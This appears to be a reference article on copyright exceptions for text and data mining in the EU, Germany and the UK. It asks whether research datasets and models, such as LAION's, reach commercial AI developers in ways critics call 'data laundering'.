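# Research exemptions for data mining and the commercial use of data gathered under them

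## Copyright, data mining and the charge of "data laundering"

Text and data mining is the automated analysis of digital works to find information such as patterns, trends and correlations. A historian who has a computer count how often newspapers used a certain word is mining, and organisations that collect pictures and text for AI models rely on the same legal rules. A computer has to copy a work to analyse it, and copyright controls copying. Legislators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan have therefore written exceptions that let people copy works for mining without asking the owner. Some of these exceptions cover only scientific or non-commercial research. Universities and nonprofit bodies have released very large datasets, and companies have trained commercial models on some of them. Critics call this "data laundering" because the university or nonprofit does the copying,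 which lets the company avoid limits it would have faced if it had copied the works itself.

### Why training a model involves copying

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it, but it does not protect facts. Anyone may read a thousand weather reports and write down the temperatures, and under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), which sets the EU's mining rules, nobody needs copyright permission to mine mere facts or data. However, software usually has to copy the whole report to find the temperature in it. If that copy is more than a brief technical one, the miner needs either the owner's permission or an exception.

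AI training increases the number of copies and spreads them among many parties. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, describe a supply chain of eight stages: creating works, converting them into digital files, compiling the files into a dataset, training a model on it, further training, deployment as a service, use by the public, and later adjustment. One company can run most of the chain, or a university can compile the dataset and a company on another continent can train the model. The dispute over laundering arises from the second arrangement.

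The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, follows the copying through this chain in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). Collectors make copies when they download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and produce filtered versions. Developers then copy the dataset again onto fast storage, and during training the software loads works in batches, which creates temporary copies that may last long enough to count in law. In the office's view, discarding the data later has no effect on whether the copying infringed.

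Training a model produces a list of numbers called weights. In the formula 2x + 5, the numbers 2 and 5 determine the result for any given x, and a modern model works on the same principle with billions of weights. They begin as random values, and training changes them a little at a time so that the model's output comes closer to the examples. The weights take up much less space than the training data. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told the office that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, while the pictures it was trained on take up roughly 80,000 gigabytes.

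So the weights cannot contain all of those pictures, though they can contain some. Researchers have prompted an image model with a person's name and got a nearly identical copy of a portrait from its training data. The office concludes that copying a model's weights infringes copyright only if the model has retained substantial protected expression from a work. A company can therefore often take over a finished model without copying, in the legal sense, any of the works used to train it.

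### What an exception does

A copyright exception lets someone do, without permission, something copyright otherwise reserves to the owner. It always limits who may copy, for what purpose, and what they may do with the copies afterwards. Because it covers only a particular person's act for a particular purpose, the copy itself remains subject to copyright. If a university lawfully copies a photograph for research and a company then copies it from the university, the company needs its own legal ground.

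EU copyright law has two exceptions for data mining. The research exemption covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions such as libraries and museums. The general exception is open to anyone, including companies, but rightholders can opt their works out, and for online material the opt-out must be machine-readable. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) explains that researchers may keep their copies, for instance to verify results, and that rightholders cannot block them by contract. It adds that commercial miners must respect opt-outs and delete their copies once they are no longer needed for mining.

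The directive's *General Provisions* define a research organisation as one whose main goal is research, or education that includes research. It must also either work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or serve a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A body does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. This stops a firm from setting up an institute it controls and passing it off as a research organisation. It does much less about a firm that controls no research body and downloads what one has released publicly.

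This gap matters because the European Union justified paying rightholders nothing under the research exemption by saying that only bodies doing scientific research could use it, so the harm to them would be "minimal". Critics who allege data laundering are in effect denying that premise.

The rules differ elsewhere. The UK exception covers only non-commercial research, while one Japanese exception covers both research and business. The United States has no specific exception for data mining and relies on fair use, a general defence under which courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work.

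### The charge

Andy Baio, an American writer and programmer, made the best-known version of the charge at the end of September 2022. The day before, Meta had announced Make-A-Video, a video generator trained on clips that academic and corporate researchers had gathered from Shutterstock and YouTube. Baio argued that academic and nonprofit researchers shield technology companies from accountability. One organisation collects the data, and perhaps trains a model, in the name of research, and a company then builds a product from the finished dataset or model. An artist who objects finds that the company selling the product did not scrape the work, while the organisation that collected it has no product.

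Rightholders' organisations took up the phrase. The Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners, told the U.S. Copyright Office that AI companies fund research or nonprofit institutions to build datasets, and sometimes models, and then use the results in proprietary products. Other groups did not think the source of funding mattered. The American Intellectual Property Law Association replied that it currently plays no meaningful role in fair use, and the Digital Media Licensing Association, whose members license images, pointed out that for-profit technology firms fund much ordinary research.

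The U.S. Copyright Office took a position between these two. It would look at each act separately (making the dataset, copying it for training, distributing the weights) and ask whether that act served a commercial purpose. Being a nonprofit or a company does not decide the question, since a nonprofit that sells subscriptions to its dataset is acting commercially, while a firm could train a model to test a new technique, publish a paper and never sell anything. On this view, financial ties between the parties are evidence of laundering but not proof. In their own comments to the office, Lee and colleagues concluded that whether a dataset counts as commercial may depend on what other people later do with it, which should worry dataset makers.

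Intent is also disputed. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) discuss "avoision", which is conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They focus on the EU's AI Act, which also exempts research, and argue largely by analogy because few cases have been documented under so new a law. One analogy is Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under the scientific exemption in the international whaling rules. They note that research-only data sometimes reaches commercial use deliberately and sometimes by accident, partly because large organisations lose track of where their data came from. A firm may also choose not to check where its data came from because not knowing is convenient.

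"Laundering" is a slightly inaccurate metaphor. Money laundering starts with a crime, whereas here the first act may be perfectly lawful, and the complaint is that a company benefits from a permission the law gave to someone else. In copyright, at least, that permission does not legally pass to the company, and copyright still applies to the data it receives. The company is better protected under other laws. Lee and colleagues explain that US rules against unauthorised access to computers, where they restrict scraping at all, typically bind only the party that did the scraping, so they usually do not reach a model trainer who receives the data later.

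### Three routes from research to commerce

A nonprofit intermediary is a nonprofit or academic body that collects data and releases it for others to use. Companies have reason to want one because processing large amounts of data is expensive and the intermediary has already done it. The legal position depends on what the intermediary releases.

A research organisation may release a link dataset, which lists the web addresses and descriptions of works but does not contain the works themselves. The best-known maker of such datasets is LAION, a German nonprofit. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the organisation downloaded pictures that an earlier web crawl had located, used a model to compute how well each picture matched its caption, and then discarded the pictures. Anyone training on the dataset must download the pictures again from the original sites. LAION claims the research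 exemption for its own copying.

The company therefore makes its own copies and has to justify them itself, but it gains a valuable selection. LAION's largest list kept about a tenth of some 50 billion image-text pairs, and nobody could have scored the rest without copying them first. The list's licence is also easy to misunderstand. In *Suggestion*, a post on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, the user adamhrv complained that the site showed a LAION dataset under a permissive Creative Commons licence. That licence covered the text file of links and gave nobody any rights in the pictures.

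The intermediary may instead release a copy dataset, which contains the works themselves, such as text, images or recordings, ready for training. The Pile, a collection for language models, draws on 22 sources, including nearly five million biomedical articles and 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing tracker. A company that downloads a copy dataset copies every work in it without visiting the original sites, so it does not encounter any paywalls or opt-outs posted there.

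The last route transfers only a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers publish the weights, and a company can run the model or train it further without seeing the data. *SHARE* (2026) describes a set of language models for the social sciences and humanities. The developers relied on the EU research exemption to train them, and released them under a licence that forbids commercial use and distillation, the training of another model on the first one's outputs. They deleted the training data from the rented American servers 30 days after training ended. The arrangement is careful, but only the licence now restrains companies.

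Across these routes, the less copying a company has to do itself, the less a rightholder has to sue over. A company working from a list must download every picture, while one that takes over model weights may copy no protected expression, even though it benefits from the researchers' use of every work in the dataset.

### A test for laundering

Critics use "laundering" for all of this, and for plain carelessness with licences as well. The test applied throughout this reference is its own, since no statute or court puts the matter in this form. It asks three questions of any chain that runs from a collector to a company:

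1. Was the first copying lawful only because of a research exemption?
2. Did the company obtain something it could not lawfully have copied itself?
3. Were the conditions attached to the data lost on the way?

Laundering in the strict sense requires a yes to the first two questions. Suppose a photographer posts pictures online with a valid opt-out. A European university copies them anyway, as the research exemption allows, and publishes a dataset containing them. A company then trains a commercial image generator on that dataset. The university had a permission that the company lacked, and the company ended up with the pictures. Now suppose the photographer never opted out. The company could have copied the same pictures under the general mining exception, so the answer to the second question is no, and getting them through the university changed little apart from the cost. One dataset can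 hold both kinds of picture, so the answer is often a proportion of the dataset rather than a yes or no for all of it.

The first question filters out a different set of cases. If the collector took books from a pirate site, a research exemption that requires lawful access probably never covered the copying. The chain then begins with an infringement that rightholders can complain about directly. For weights, the second question needs a slightly wider reading. Because the works themselves are not passed on, the "something" is a model trained on works the company could not have copied.

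A chain that meets only the third question involves a different wrong. Suppose a university scans novels whose copyright has expired and releases the collection for non-commercial use only. A hosting site drops that condition from its page, and a company trains on the collection. No exemption was needed, and the company could have scanned the same novels itself. It may have broken the university's terms, but no novelist has lost a protection that copyright gave them. An accurate label would have prevented this wrong, whereas the photographer's pictures would still have reached a commercial model even if every page had accurately stated the research purpose.

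A company can use laundered data without knowing it if the conditions on the data's use were lost as the data was passed on. LAION warned on the page announcing an early dataset, LAION-400M, that it had built the collection for research and did not mean it for "any real-world production or application". Such a warning binds hardly anyone, and someone who gets the file elsewhere may never read it.

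Five kinds of evidence bear on the three questions. Statutes establish who may copy what, and so govern the first two questions, but they cannot show what anyone did. Judgments apply the rules to proven facts, usually for one dataset or model in one country. Documented cases trace a named dataset into a named model, often through the developer's own technical paper. They are the best evidence that such chains exist but a poor guide to how common they are, because they include only the cases somebody noticed. Audits examine hundreds or thousands of datasets at once and can count missing or wrong licences, which makes them strong evidence on the third question, but a licence label seldom records which exception the original collector relied on. Mandatory disclosures come from the companies themselves and can cover datasets that no outsider has identified, but they are limited to what the law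 makes a company reveal.

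## What EU law lets a research body copy, keep and pass on

Two of the three questions in the test for laundering depend on the wording of a statute. They are whether the first copying relied on a research exemption and whether the company could lawfully have made the same copies itself. In the European Union that statute is the 2019 copyright directive. A directive requires member states to write certain rules into their own law, so in practice a German university relies on the German Copyright Act. The 2019 directive opens with recitals, numbered explanations that courts use to interpret the articles but that create no rights by themselves. In October 2026 *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) still presented Articles 3 and 4 as the EU's framework for mining. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room*, the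 European Parliament has urged the European Commission to adapt copyright to generative AI, but the 2019 text remains the law.

### Two exceptions for mining

Article 2 of the European Union's directive defines mining as any automated technique that analyses digital text and data "in order to generate information". The definition does not limit what the miner later does with that information.

Articles 3 and 4 both permit "reproductions and extractions" for mining, though they differ in other ways. "Extraction" comes from EU database law, which lets anyone who has invested substantially in assembling a database stop others from taking all or much of its contents. The directive that contains the two articles also gives press publishers control for two years over how online services use their publications, and both articles make an exception to that right.

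| | Research exemption (Article 3) | General mining exception (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations; publicly accessible libraries and museums; archives; film and audio heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
| Opt-out | Has no effect | Removes the work from the exception; for online material it must be machine-readable |
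| Storage | As long as research needs the copies, including to check results, with appropriate security | As long as the mining needs the copies |
| Contract terms that forbid mining | Unenforceable | Enforceable |
| Computer programs | Outside the exemption | Within the exception |

Article 4 makes an exception to the EU's software directive, but Article 3 does not. A university that mines source code therefore depends on the general exception in Article 4, like any company, and must respect opt-outs.

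Article 7 voids contract terms that conflict with Article 3, but not terms that conflict with Article 4. If a university and a drug company both subscribe to a journal database under terms that forbid mining, the university can ignore the ban, but the drug company must follow it. As Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains, a publisher cannot restore the ban by arguing that a subscriber who breaks the terms has no lawful access.

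*PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025), a guide for social media researchers, applies the two regimes to the discussion site Reddit. Reddit prohibits scraping in its terms and uses a file on its server to tell all crawlers to stay out. Oh and colleagues conclude that a company must treat this as an opt-out, while a qualifying research organisation may disregard the terms. Researchers can still meet technical barriers, because Article 3 lets rightholders protect the security and integrity of their systems, for instance by checking who is logging in. Oh and colleagues think a limit on requests per minute is probably proportionate, but a blanket ban on automated access probably is not. *Development of Large Language Models* (Ørstavik, 2025) records a further worry, that publishers will charge more for subscriptions that researchers want to mine. Ørstavik expects that fighting such practices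 in court would be slow and costly.

Both exceptions require lawful access. Recital 14 counts subscriptions, open access licences and content "freely available online", but scholars disagree about whether freely available content includes pirated copies that anyone can download. Stober and Dornis, in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, conclude that it does. Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training Done for “Research” and “Learning”*, argues that a work is lawfully accessible only if the rightholder or the law authorised its publication. Rosati relies on a ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to allow private copying from unlawful sources. That ruling makes Rosati's reading the safer one, and under it a dataset built from a pirate library would fall outside both exceptions.

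Article 7 also subjects both exceptions to the "three-step test", which comes from international copyright treaties. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. In Rosati's view, this rules out training a music generator on unlicensed songs, since the generator would compete with the record labels. *Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test* (2026) questions whether the international test applies to copies made for mining at all. Even if it does not, Article 7 applies the EU's own version of the test, so the objection affects what the EU is free to legislate more than what it has already enacted.

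### Keeping companies from capturing a research body

Article 3 does not require the research to be non-commercial. The directive restrains companies mainly by limiting who may copy, so much depends on the definition of a research organisation. Universities, research institutes and hospitals that carry out research can qualify. Ørstavik says the body need not have its seat in the EU, as long as the research takes place there. The definition excludes start-ups and individual researchers, and critics have attacked the directive for that.

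The safeguard against company control excludes a research body only if a company has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. Recital 12 describes decisive influence as control arising from "structural situations", such as the company being a shareholder or member.

An institute does not qualify as a research organisation if, for example, a chip maker owns most of its shares and receives its datasets six months before anyone else. The institute keeps its status if the chip maker only donates computing time, holds no shares or seats, and downloads the datasets on the day of publication. Cases in between are harder to judge. The recital gives shareholding and membership only as examples, so other structural ties may count. Rosati objects that the Hamburg court in LAION's case gave no weight to the key positions that a commercial partner's employees held in the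 organisation.

The test is weak for public datasets, because a body that releases everything to everyone at the same time gives nobody preferential access, whoever controls it. Recital 12 is somewhat stricter than Article 2, because its test is whether a company's control *could* lead to such access. Ørstavik recommends that privately owned institutes write explicit guarantees against preferential access into their statutes.

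Rosati would narrow the definition further by requiring formal recognition from a public authority, and questions whether LAION, which has none, could qualify. The text does not support this well, because Article 2 requires state recognition only under the public-interest route, which it separates with "or" from the not-for-profit route. A nonprofit whose main goal is scientific research can therefore qualify without state recognition.

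The directive also encourages partnerships with companies. Under recital 11, a research organisation keeps the exemption when it works in a public-private partnership, and it may rely on private partners to carry out the mining, for instance with the partners' own tools. Rosati takes this to mean that the partner may supply tools while the research organisation does the mining. The recital's wording seems to go a little further and let a company's engineers run the crawler for the university. On either reading, Article 3 does not cover the partner's own projects, such as copying the finished dataset to train its own model.

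### How Germany wrote the rules into its law

German law matters here because LAION is based in Germany and because the law specifies who may receive copies, which the directive mostly leaves open. Germany had allowed data mining for research since 2018 in return for payment. The 2021 reform that implemented the directive dropped the payment requirement, according to a summary from Hochschule Kaiserslautern (2021). The summary gives training AI for commercial applications as an example of what the new general exception permits.

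Germany's general exception, section 44b of the Copyright Act, closely follows Article 4 and expressly requires miners to delete copies they no longer need. As under Article 4, a rightholder's reservation of rights for works online must be machine-readable, and German judges have had to consider whether a sentence in ordinary language on a web page qualifies.

Section 60d contains the research exemption. It covers research organisations and heritage institutions, as the directive requires, and adds individual researchers with non-commercial purposes. It excludes a research organisation if a company it works with has a determining influence (*bestimmenden Einfluss*) over it and preferential access to its findings, which matches the directive's test of decisive influence. The English translation on the website of Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice uses "a certain degree of influence" instead,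 which sounds like a much lower bar.

The limits on sharing are in section 60d(4). Those who pursue non-commercial purposes may make their copies available to two groups:

- a specifically delimited circle of people, for their joint scientific research;
- individual third persons who monitor the quality of the research.

Access to the shared copies must end as soon as the joint research or the monitoring does. Germany's ordinary research exception, section 60c, generally allows researchers to share up to 15 per cent of a work with a limited circle of people. Section 60d has no percentage limit, so colleagues on a joint project can exchange whole books or image collections. A research organisation pursuing a commercial purpose may still copy works under section 60d, but it may not share the copies.

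Research organisations and heritage institutions may then keep their copies for as long as they need them to do the research or check its findings, provided they secure them against unauthorised use. That permission does not cover individual researchers, so a doctoral student who mines newspapers independently may make the copies but has no express right to archive them.

Other member states may draw these lines differently. Recital 15 leaves peer review and joint research to an older, optional exception from 2001, which covers only non-commercial purposes. The result can be strict, as in Poland, where the developers of *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, relied mainly on the research provision of the Polish Copyright Act. They took it to require a closed group of identified researchers, no public dissemination of the works and no commercial gain.

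### Publishing links

A research organisation that has copied a million pictures to score them can publish the scores and web addresses without sharing the pictures. Copyright does not protect information such as scores and addresses, and the directive expressly exempts hyperlinks from the press publishers' right. A list that reproduces long captions may contain protected text, however, because the Court of Justice has held that an extract of eleven words can be original enough for protection.

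The research exemption does not cover a company that downloads pictures using a research body's list of web addresses. Each file the company stores is a new reproduction that it has made itself, and Article 3 exempts only reproductions "made by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions" for scientific research. The company therefore has to look to Article 4, which requires that it have lawful access to the picture, that the rightholder has not reserved its use, and that the company keep the copy no longer than mining requires.

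If 150 of the 1,000 pictures on a list carry a valid opt-out, the university could lawfully copy all 1,000, but the company can copy only 850 under Article 4 and needs a licence for the rest. The list probably won't show which 150 these are, because the university had no reason to record opt-outs that didn't affect it. The company must therefore check for itself on the day it downloads, because Article 4 depends on whether the rightholder has reserved the work against the company's own use. A photographer who opts out a year after the list appears is protected against every later download under Article 4.

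The law gives opted-out works the same protection whether or not a university has listed them. If a company downloads all 1,000 pictures, it infringes copyright in the 150 reserved ones, and the photographers can sue it. But the company can lawfully read the scores for those 150 pictures, and so learn about works it could not have mined itself. Those scores exist only because the university was allowed to copy the pictures.

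This may not help photographers much, because they first have to discover the download. Their position against the list's maker is also weak. The law firm Freshfields reports that two Hamburg courts have dismissed a photographer's claim against LAION. That case concerned LAION's own copying, not anything a company did with the list.

### Sharing the copies

Articles 3 and 4 permit copying and extraction but not distribution or publication, which copyright reserves to the owner under separate rights. Rosati concludes that making a dataset available to third parties falls outside both exceptions. Oh and colleagues likewise find that the exemption lets researchers build a dataset from lawfully collected social media posts, but that they have no clear legal ground for passing it on.

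According to Ørstavik, a research organisation that has cleaned and annotated texts for one model can probably reuse them for another, provided the new project is also scientific research. Ørstavik considers it legally doubtful to license or sell the texts to another research organisation, because this could go beyond normal exploitation and harm those who hold rights in the underlying databases. Article 3 does not cover licensing them to a company at all.

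Under German law, a public download page clearly does not meet the requirements of section 60d, because access is not limited to a defined group of people and has no end date. A university that posts copyrighted novels on such a page infringes copyright, even if it scanned them lawfully for research.

The company that downloads those novels makes its own copies, and Article 4 may not cover them. The article applies to "lawfully accessible works", but recital 18 requires the user to have accessed the work lawfully. Suppose a novelist published a story on a personal website without any opt-out, and the company took it from the university's unlawful collection instead. The story was lawfully accessible, since the company could have visited the website, but the company did not access it lawfully if the source infringed. On the recital's wording, a company can therefore lose the general mining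 exception by copying from a research dataset, even for works that nobody opted out.

### Publishing the weights

Ørstavik argues that a library may train a language model under Article 3 even if it plans from the outset to release the model. If the weights contain no reproduction of a training text, the library needs no exception to publish them, and companies may use them commercially. A law firm could then run a model trained on a national law library's whole collection, including works whose publishers had opted out. The firm could also train the model further on other texts if that copying complied with Article 4, but it could not train on the library's own materials unless rightholders had a chance to opt out.

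If Ørstavik is right, an opted-out work can help shape a commercial product without anyone in the chain infringing copyright. The library was allowed to copy the work, publishing the weights requires no permission, and the law firm never copies it. This would be a lawful form of what critics call data laundering, and it would result from the structure of the directive.

Rosati objects that the public interest behind Article 3 does not extend to later uses of the results. That is a fair point about the exemption's purpose, but it does not make releasing the results unlawful. Copyright does not restrict publishing a file that contains no protected expression, so the publisher needs no exemption.

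The condition about reproductions is the more serious obstacle. Stober and Dornis cite experiments in which larger language models memorised two to five times as much training text as smaller models of the same family. It is therefore harder to be sure that a larger model's weights contain none of the works. Oh and colleagues regard publishing weights as legally uncertain and suggest that researchers consider publishing the model's design and training procedure instead.

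Stober and Dornis also make a more radical objection, that training a generative model is not mining at all. Mining extracts knowledge from data, as when software identifies the key of a song. A generative model approximates the distribution of its training data in order to produce more material like it, and nobody can use it directly to discover patterns. If they are right, neither exception covers generative training, and a university needs the rightholders' permission just as a company does. Datasets that researchers lawfully built for analysis could not simply be reused to train generative models, and the researchers might face legal risk if other people did so.

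This is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition, which covers automated techniques that analyse data to generate information. The statistics that a model learns are information about its training data. Ørstavik reads the definition as covering most machine learning, because it concerns how information is extracted and doesn't address how anyone uses it. A recital of the EU's AI Act also treats the mining exceptions as relevant to AI training. *We need to talk about the EU TDM exception and AI training*, on the blog TechnoLlama, points out that courts in Hamburg and Munich have treated AI training as within the mining exceptions.

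Groups representing people who would benefit if AI developers had to buy licences paid for the two restrictive studies. IFPI, the international federation of the recording industry, requested Rosati's. Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of authors' and performers' organisations, commissioned the study on which Stober and Dornis build, as they told heise online's *Copyright and AI training*. This does not refute the arguments, but it is a reason to check them against the statute, which supports Rosati's case on the sharing of copies much better than the claim that generative training is not mining.

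### Open science against closed circles

Section 60d restricts sharing, but public research funders push for it. Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, requires open access to data from the projects it funds. The EU's Open Data Directive, also from 2019, requires research data to be openly available and prevents public bodies from using their own database rights to block reuse. If a university has mined a million copyrighted articles, posting them online would not satisfy all of these rules.

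Ørstavik argues that the legislators did not think through what happens after training. A public research institution's mission includes sharing its results for the benefit of society, companies included, but the mining exceptions cover only the training phase. Other scientists need the training texts to check a model for bias or reproduce a finding, and the exceptions give them no general right to see those texts. Ørstavik also fears that if the lawfulness of releasing a model depends on whether it retains copies, researchers may choose a technique because it is legally safe, even when another would have produced a fairer or more accurate model.

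The argument for the limits is that the directive assumes research copying does rightholders only minimal harm, and this assumption fails if the copies then circulate freely. The argument is strong against releasing copies to the public, since a novelist whose books are in a public download has clearly lost more than the directive intended. It is weaker against giving other researchers access, since they would use the texts for the same purpose as the first group. Section 60d partly meets Ørstavik's concern by letting individual outsiders check the quality of the research, but their access ends when the checking is done.

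Oh and colleagues collect ways around the conflict:

- publish only the identifiers of posts, so that other researchers can fetch them from the platform;
- release synthetic data with similar statistical properties;
- let outsiders analyse the data remotely in a secure environment without downloading it;
- use the access programmes that platforms run for researchers.

Remote analysis fits the directive best, because the copies stay where the research organisation lawfully made them. Sharing identifiers is like sharing a dataset of links. Each new user needs their own legal ground to copy the posts and cannot retrieve any that their authors have since deleted.

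The team behind *SHARE*, a set of models for the social sciences and humanities, tried to satisfy both sides by releasing the weights but prohibiting commercial use. Authors and publishers had told the team that commercial AI companies were exploiting their work. The team processed the raw texts only on servers in the EU and sent them to the training computers in the US as tokens, the numerical codes in which a language model reads text. The ban on commercial use does not fit the preamble to the Open Data Directive, which describes open access as free of any restriction on reuse except a duty to credit the author. By Ørstavik's reasoning, the team could have left the ban out, provided the weights contain no copies of the texts. The exemption the team relied on did not require the ban, which it added at the authors' request.

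## UK law: mining for non-commercial research only

The United Kingdom has no counterpart to the EU's general mining exception, so a company that copies protected works in the UK to train a commercial model normally needs a licence, even if the rightsholders have not opted out. The only UK exception written for mining is section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, added by the *Copyright and Rights in Performances (Research, Education, Libraries and Archives) Regulations 2014*. Whereas the EU research exemption mainly restricts who may copy, section 29A is open to anyone, from a university to a hobbyist, but it allows copying only for non-commercial research and forbids passing the copies on.

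Laundering in the strict sense requires that a company obtain something it could not lawfully have copied itself. In the UK, a company could almost never have lawfully copied the works itself, so the remaining question is whether the researcher can lawfully pass anything to the company.

### The conditions for copying

The person making the copy must have lawful access to the work. The Intellectual Property Office's leaflet *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) explains this as a legal right to read it, for instance through a paid subscription or an open licence. Researchers with that right may copy whole works, but they must still pay for any subscription needed to read them. In the consultation behind the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some researchers said that "lawful access" was ambiguous and feared that cautious institutions would interpret it too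 narrowly. Many rightholders said that it clearly excludes pirated material.

The copy must also be made for a computational analysis "for the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose". Because of the word "sole", the exception does not cover copying that has even one commercial aim alongside academic ones. Researchers must acknowledge their sources unless this is impossible, and the Intellectual Property Office accepts that in a large analysis they may name the databases they used instead of every work.

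Section 29A makes a contract term unenforceable to the extent that it prevents copying that the section allows. A publisher can still decide how much material a subscription includes and set reasonable limits on download speeds. Some respondents to the government's draft of the 2014 exceptions doubted that EU and international law allowed it to override contracts in this way. In its *Technical Review of Draft Legislation on Copyright Exceptions*, the Intellectual Property Office replied that EU copyright law left member states free to legislate on contracts, and that the rest of each contract would stay in force.

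Section 29A applies only to copyright. The UK, like the EU, protects databases under a separate right, so a university that copies most of a database may still face a claim from its maker.

### The rule against passing copies on

Under section 29A(2), a person infringes copyright by transferring a copy made under the exemption to anyone else, or by using it for any purpose other than non-commercial research, unless the copyright owner agrees.

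If a university copies 50,000 newspaper articles through its subscription and sends them to a translation company to train a commercial model, the university infringes copyright. If the company obtains the files and trains on them, it infringes too. Restricting use in this way is unusual, because copyright mostly restricts acts such as copying and publishing, not merely using a copy. The subsection does not specify who must use the copy, so as worded it covers the company as well as the university. In the EU, the newspaper would have to base its claim against the company on the new copies that the company made.

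If the university sells or rents out the articles, or offers to, the law also treats them as infringing copies for that deal and, if the deal itself infringes, for all later purposes. A business that possesses or trades in infringing copies can be liable if it knows, or has reason to believe, that they infringe. A buyer therefore cannot make the files lawful by reselling them. However, this rule covers only sale and hire, and universities and nonprofit bodies usually release datasets free of charge. For a free download, rightholders have to rely on the rules against transferring the copies or using them for other purposes, and on their ordinary right to control publication online.

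The ban on transfers also applies to scientific cooperation. Section 29A has no equivalent of the German rules on sharing copies for joint research and quality checks. Even if two universities subscribe to the same journals, one may not send its mined copies to the other. It could probably let the other's researchers analyse the copies remotely, since the person who makes a copy need not be the person who analyses it. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* tells researchers never to share the copied texts, but that they may publish their own code and findings, such as word frequencies.

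A UK university can publish a dataset of links without transferring any copies, but no exception covers a company that downloads the listed works in the UK. A photographer whose pictures are listed can object without having opted out. Passing on a trained model is therefore the most plausible lawful way for UK research to reach a company.

### Company funding, later sales and published weights

According to the Intellectual Property Office's leaflet, which is guidance and not law, a university researcher who does contract research for an outside company is unlikely to qualify and will probably need the rightholders' agreement. A researcher in a department partly funded by a company is likely to be fine if the researcher chooses the topics and publishes without interference. Company funding therefore does not by itself make research commercial. The EU test is whether a company controls the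 research body, whereas the UK test is the purpose of each project, so in the UK one university can have some projects that qualify and others that don't.

On the office's reading, researchers may publish their results under licences that allow commercial use, or commercialise them in other ways, provided the original purpose was solely non-commercial. Linguists who mine novels to study how dialects change could therefore lawfully found a company two years later on what they learned. If they wrote the business plan before they copied the novels, they have probably infringed. The evidence of their purpose would be in emails, contracts and grant applications, which an outside novelist cannot easily see. Sheffield gives its researchers a stricter warning, that the exception covers no purpose that is even indirectly profit-making.

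The leaflet does not discuss model weights. If weights contain no protected expression, they look like any other result of an analysis, and companies may use them, because the ban on transfers applies to the copies and not to what researchers learn from them. RELX, which publishes scientific journals, wants the government's guidance to require licences from the original copyright owners before anyone commercialises a model trained under section 29A. That would prevent unlicensed commercial use of these models, but nothing in the section's wording supports it, and guidance cannot add a condition that Parliament left out.

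If the weights do reproduce a novel, publishing them gives other people a copy of it. The researchers' plans also matter more in the UK than under EU law, where Ørstavik thinks a library may train a model intending to release it to everyone, including companies. A UK laboratory that trains a model to license it to companies has a commercial purpose from the start. A laboratory that simply publishes its weights for other scientists is much safer, even though companies can download them too.

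### Reform plans from 2022 to 2026

The non-commercial limit comes from EU law. According to Stevens & Bolton's *Fair dealing v fair use*, the UK's older research exception was open to businesses until 31 October 2003, when the UK narrowed it to comply with an EU directive. After Brexit, the government was free to reconsider the limit.

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception* (2022) reported that on 28 June 2022 the government announced a planned exception for mining for any purpose, after a consultation the previous winter that received 61 responses. Linklaters' *UK Government announces new copyright exception for commercial text and data mining* explains that rightholders could not have opted out or excluded mining by contract, though they could still have controlled access to their works. The plan also covered the database right,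 which section 29A does not. The creative industries objected, and ministers dropped the plan in early 2023. That July, Bristows' *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023) described the surviving exception as very narrow and as a competitive disadvantage for the UK.

A new consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. This time the government preferred an exception with an opt-out, like the EU's. It received 11,520 responses:

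- 81 per cent wanted stronger copyright, with licences required in all cases;
- 10 per cent wanted to leave the law alone;
- 3 per cent supported the government's own proposal;
- fewer still supported a broad exception with no opt-out.

Many responses repeated template letters, so the percentages are a better guide to who mobilised than to public opinion. Even so, very few responses supported the government's proposal.

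Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill at the time, and copyright became one of the main disputes. The resulting Act of 2025 required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment (section 135) and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development (section 136). Reed Smith's *UK Copyright and AI Report* gives the deadline as 18 March 2026, and the government published both documents that day.

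In its report, the UK government dropped its preference for an exception with an opt-out and decided not to pursue a broad exception for now. It promised not to reform the law until it was confident that a change would benefit both the economy and creators. It also left section 29A unchanged, because it did not consider it a significant obstacle to licensing and feared that narrowing it would harm researchers whose work does not involve AI. The *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* found that the economic effect of the present mining rules is uncertain, though they might be limiting growth.

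On 27 August 2026 the government answered Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the works they train on. The government repeated that it would change copyright law only if confident that the change was workable, and pointed to a review of how creators can control their work online. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee for culture and media, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries. In the House of Commons letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked when the review would appear and which minister was in charge of AI and copyright after a reorganisation of government.

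### The case for widening the exception and the case against

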